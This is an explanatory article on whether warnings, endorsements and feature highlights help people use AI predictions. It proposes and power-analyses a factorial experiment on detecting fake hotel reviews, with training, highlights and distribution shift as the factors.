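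Software can point out the unfamiliar items. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested this on numerical predictions, where people see an AI's estimate and adjust it. The best adjustment is larger for outliers, which differ from the training data, than for inliers, which resemble it. People who saw both kinds made adjustments that were too similar for the two. Their predictions were 143% to 176% farther from the best prediction than those of people who saw only inliers or only outliers.

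Suppose the best adjustment is 2 units for inliers and 10 for outliers. Someone who adjusts everything by 6 is off by 4 each time, even though their average adjustment is right. If a message leads them to adjust inliers by 4 and outliers by 8, they are off by only 2 each time.

In a second experiment, a warning on outliers reduced people's distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%. An endorsement, which told people when an item resembled the training data, reduced it by 28%. Both messages together reduced it by 49%, close to the 53% we would expect if each had its full effect independently. In a third experiment, the messages also worked when some items fell only just outside the range of the training data.

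These people did become more selective, since they treated outliers and inliers more differently than before. Unlike the debugging exercise, the messages identified which items to treat with caution when people had to decide, so they didn't have to discover a pattern or remember a lesson. But adjusting a number is more forgiving than choosing between "fake" and "genuine", because a person can move part of the way from the AI's answer.

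*Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) gave people a confidence score based on how closely an item resembled the training data. When the score was low, participants trusted the prediction less and were less willing to make a medical decision. This is also a selective response, but it concerns trust and willingness to act, which may not lead to more correct decisions.

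A warning about unfamiliarity is also limited because it indicates that the model is probably less accurate than usual, but not whether it is less accurate than the person using it. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model was still about eight points more accurate than unaided people on short biographies, so anyone who reacted to a warning by ignoring the model's answer on all of them would have lost that advantage. A better warning would take the person's accuracy into account, as Mozannar and colleagues did when they chose which lesson to attach to each example.

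## What experiment would show that one of these factors changes the effect of highlights?

The hotel-review experiments, and most experiments on teaching people where a model fails, lacked some of the groups needed to show whether training makes highlights more useful. A better experiment would include trained and untrained people, show highlights to half of each group, and test everyone on both familiar and unfamiliar items. No published study seems to have done all of this. The design below is a proposal, including any recommendation without a named source.

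Suppose the task is again to spot fake hotel reviews. Software assigns each participant at random to one of four groups. Everyone judges 40 reviews in random order and sees the model's predicted label for each one. Twenty of the reviews resemble the model's training data, and the other 20 don't.

| Group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Untrained, label only | Baseline accuracy with the label and nothing else |
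| Untrained, label and highlights | What highlights add when people must interpret them alone |
| Trained, label only | What the tutorial adds by itself |
| Trained, label and highlights | Whether the two together do more, or less, than the sum of their separate effects |

The untrained groups should spend the same time on the same practice reviews as the trained groups, but without answers or explanations. Otherwise the apparent effect of the tutorial would include the effect of ordinary practice. A fifth group with no help would show whether assisted people do better than unaided people, but it isn't needed to test whether training changes the effect of highlights.

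### Why everyone sees the predicted label

Signed highlights reveal much of the predicted label. If people who saw them were compared with people who saw neither the highlights nor the label, a difference in accuracy could be due to the highlights themselves or to knowing the model's prediction.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, included a group that saw only the model's label. The model first detects features that people can understand, such as time pressure in an email, and uses them to predict whether the email is fraudulent. People judged 76% of emails correctly without help, 81% with the label, and 83% with the label and the detected features. Without the label-only group, the features would have seemed to add 7 points. The label alone added 5 of those points, and the other 2 were not statistically significant.

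In a second study, people told two species of sparrow apart. Those with the label and features did significantly better than those without help (82% against 73%, p = 0.016), while those with only the label did not (79%, p = 0.512). The two assisted groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 1), so these results don't show that the features made the difference. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against the same mistake when testing whether one factor changes the effect of another. If highlights have a significant effect on trained people but not on untrained people, researchers still have to test the difference between the two effects to show that training changes the effect.

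### Why each person always or never sees highlights

Showing each person highlights on a random half of the reviews would cost less, but someone who has seen "Chicago" in red may remember it when they reach a review without highlights. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, prove that assigning help decision by decision gives a biased estimate of its overall effect if each earlier use raises later performance, or if each lowers it. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes with repeated exposure.

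*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave clinicians AI advice on three of four cases and observed their unaided decisions on the fourth. A clinician who has already seen the advice on other patients may decide differently from one who has never seen it.

Wang and Baiocchi also distinguish the immediate effect of help from habituation. Suppose that on the thirtieth review, highlights add 8 points for people seeing them for the first time but only 3 for people who have had them throughout. Habituation has then reduced the effect by 5 points. Measuring this would require adding or removing highlights partway through for some participants. That leaves fewer people for the main comparison, so to test whether a factor changes the effect of highlights, it is better to show each participant highlights either always or never.

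### Asking about intuitions first

Participants should report their beliefs before they see a tutorial or any highlights, because *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* points out that explanations can activate intuitions. An exit survey like the one Liu and colleagues used can't separate the beliefs people already had from those they formed during the study.

A questionnaire could list 20 words, including "Chicago" and "bathroom", and ask whether each suggests a fake review, a genuine one or neither. Researchers can score the answers against the pattern in the labelled reviews to see whether a person's intuitions are right, and against the model's coefficients to see whether the person shares the model's mistakes. Because the questions may lead people to look for those words, every participant should answer them, preferably a few days before the task.

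Researchers still can't assign existing intuitions at random, so something related to intuition could be what actually changes the effect of highlights. In simulated data from Rohrer and Arslan (2021), a stress-reduction programme seemed to help neurotic people more (an interaction of 0.38), even after an adjustment for gender (0.33). But the interaction fell to −0.02 when the analysis allowed the programme's effect to differ between women and men. People with good intuitions about hotel reviews may also read or travel more, so the analysis should let the effect of highlights vary with reading and travel too. *Interacting With Curves* adds that assuming a straight-line relationship can produce false interactions, so researchers should also check for curved relationships.

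### The regression

The analysis predicts whether person p judges review i correctly:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁H + β₂T + β₃S + β₄HT + β₅HS + β₆TS + β₇HTS + uₚ + aₚS + vᵢ + bᵢH

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. H stands for highlights, T for training and S for an unfamiliar (shifted) review. Each equals +½ when present and −½ when absent. With this coding, each main effect is an average over the other factors, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. If the values were 0 and 1, β₁ would measure the effect of highlights only for untrained people judging familiar reviews.

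| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | The overall level of performance |
| β₁H | The average effect of highlights |
| β₂T | The average effect of training |
| β₃S | The average effect of a review being unfamiliar to the model |
| β₄HT | How much training changes the effect of highlights |
| β₅HS | How much unfamiliarity changes the effect of highlights |
| β₆TS | How much unfamiliarity changes the effect of training |
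| β₇HTS | How much β₄ differs between unfamiliar and familiar reviews |
| uₚ | How skilled person p is |
| aₚS | How person p's response to unfamiliar reviews differs from the average |
| vᵢ | How easy review i is |
| bᵢH | How the benefit of highlights on review i differs from the average |

The terms u, a, v and b are random effects, which treat people and reviews as samples from larger populations. Bogani and colleagues included u and v but not a or b. The b term matters because highlights may help on one review and mislead on the next. Leaving it out would make the results look more certain for new reviews than they are. To study intuition, researchers can add each person's score and its product with H to the model.

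### Percentage points and log-odds can disagree

Moderation can appear on one scale and vanish on the other, as in these invented results:

| Group | Label only | Label and highlights | Gain in points | Odds of being right | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 75% | 25 | 1 → 3 | 1.10 |
| Trained | 75% | 90% | 15 | 3 → 9 | 1.10 |

In percentage points, training reduces the benefit of highlights by 10. In log-odds it changes nothing, because highlights triple the odds in both groups.

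Collecting more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement. In an example from Grossmann's *The Problem with Interactions* (2025), three groups have success rates of 60%, 30% and 80%. There is no interaction on the percentage scale if the fourth group's rate is 50%, but on the log-odds scale that rate would have to be 53.3%. With enough people, an interaction of zero on one scale would therefore be statistically significant on the other. The interaction can even change direction between scales. In another of Rohrer and Arslan's simulations, a mentoring programme reduced resignations by 13.9 points among on-site staff and 3.4 among remote staff, but its effect in log-odds was larger for remote staff.

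Rohrer and Arslan recommend reporting both scales. For highlights, the main scale should be percentage points, because a website's managers want to know how many more reviews their moderators will judge correctly. Researchers can fit the regression in log-odds, convert its predictions to percentages, and commit to this choice before they see the data. The choice doesn't affect the direction of the result if highlights help trained people and harm untrained ones. It also matters less when accuracy is near 50%. The pieced-together hotel-review figures, which range from about 55% to 73%, give a result in the same direction on both scales.

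### How many people the study needs

Power is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For 80% power, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. Assume that people's scores within a group have a standard deviation of 12 points, close to the estimate for the hotel-review experiments. With 80 people per group:

| Comparison | Standard error | Detectable with 80% power |
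|---|---|---|
| Difference between two groups | 12 × √(2/80) = 1.90 | 5.3 points |
| Difference of differences across four groups | 12 × √(4/80) = 2.68 | 7.5 points |

The second standard error is larger because all four groups contribute noise. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that the smallest group contributes the most, so the groups should be equal in size.

If highlights add about 10 points, a study of this size could reliably detect training's influence only if training changed that benefit by three-quarters. Detecting a 3-point interaction takes

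n = 4 × (2.8 × 12 / 3)² ≈ 502 people per group

That is 2,008 people in total after exclusions, or 1,688 more than the original 320. Bogani and colleagues excluded 9% of participants in one study and 38% in the other, mainly for inattention. At those rates, researchers would have to recruit about 2,200 or 3,200 people.

With only 80 people per group, a true 3-point interaction would be significant about 20% of the time. An estimate would have to reach about 5.3 points to be significant, so a significant result would greatly exaggerate the effect. Such low power is common. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 psychology studies and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%.

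A non-significant result would not show that training makes no difference either. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), the statistician Jerzy Neyman described a crossed design in 1935 in which a real interaction was not significant, yet the average effects were quite different from the effects within each group. Researchers should therefore report a confidence interval for the interaction, whether or not it is significant.

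The 3-point target should be the smallest change that would matter in practice, not an estimate from a pilot study. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) chose a sample size of 300 by simulating data from a regression fitted to a 57-person pilot. Simulation is a good way to plan for a regression with random effects, but a pilot that small gives poor estimates of interactions. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) describes a 200-person pilot that finds a 4-point benefit with a standard error of 4. If the true benefit is 1 point, a study planned around the pilot's estimate needs 16 times as many people as planned. Detecting an interaction half the size of the true benefit takes another 16 times as many.

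Testing each person on more reviews also reduces the number of people needed. When people are right about 65% of the time, luck alone gives their scores on 20 reviews a standard deviation of nearly 11 points. Using all 40 reviews to test the effect of training would reduce the total standard deviation from 12 points to about 9, so the experiment would need roughly 300 people per group.

Adding participants doesn't make up for using too few different reviews, however. Suppose the benefit of highlights varies from review to review with a standard deviation of 10 points. If everyone judged the same 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar reviews, the study couldn't reliably detect a difference in average benefit smaller than 8.9 points between the two kinds, no matter how many people took part. Drawing each person's reviews from pools of 180 of each kind, as Liu and colleagues did, lowers that limit to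 about 3 points.

### Unfamiliar to the model but no harder for people

Unfamiliar reviews may also be harder for people to judge, as the younger defendants were in Liu and colleagues' study. To control for this, researchers could have unaided people judge a large pool of reviews, then pair familiar and unfamiliar reviews that people judge with similar accuracy. But if only 20 people judge each review, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so some pairs will seem equally difficult only by chance. A new group of unaided people would have to judge the paired reviews to check that their difficulty matches.

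A better experiment would keep the same reviews and change the model's training data. Researchers could train one classifier on reviews of Chicago hotels and another on reviews of New York hotels, then randomly assign half the participants to each model and test everyone on reviews from both cities. Each review would come from the city that one of the models was trained on, but not the other. Across all participants, the same reviews would therefore appear with and without a distribution shift, so the two conditions would be equally hard for unaided people.

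The models would still make more mistakes on unfamiliar reviews. Researchers who want to know how well highlights would work in practice should keep that difference in error rates. Those who want to know whether the highlights get worse should analyse the model's right and wrong predictions separately. In the email study, showing the detected features with the label raised people's accuracy from 55% to 68% on emails the model got wrong. If highlights work similarly, a shift that causes more model errors could increase their average benefit even if their quality stays the same. Serrano-Serrat observes in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions* that researchers rarely specify which causal quantity they want to estimate. In this experiment, the overall effect of highlights and their separate effects on right and wrong predictions could lead to opposite conclusions.

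### More than one model and dataset

A study of one model on one collection of reviews is weak evidence about other models or tasks, even with thousands of participants. Bogani and colleagues used the same kind of model in both of their studies and let some people correct the features it had detected. In the sparrow task, those people were right 88% of the time when they made a correction and 79% when they didn't. In the email task, the figures were 82% and 83%, respectively. The researchers suggest that letting people correct features works best when the task feels difficult and the features are easy to identify. But the sparrow task differed from the email task in both respects, so the comparison can't show which one mattered.

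Liu and colleagues tested only linear models, and they expect people to find complex models even harder to understand. A follow-up should therefore include at least one neural network as well as a linear classifier.

The experiment could also spread the 2,000 participants over five datasets, with 100 people per group in each. Each dataset alone could reliably detect only an interaction of about 6.7 points or more, but the combined data would be nearly as precise as a single large study if the interaction were the same in all five. Unlike a study with one dataset, this design could also show whether the interaction varies between datasets.
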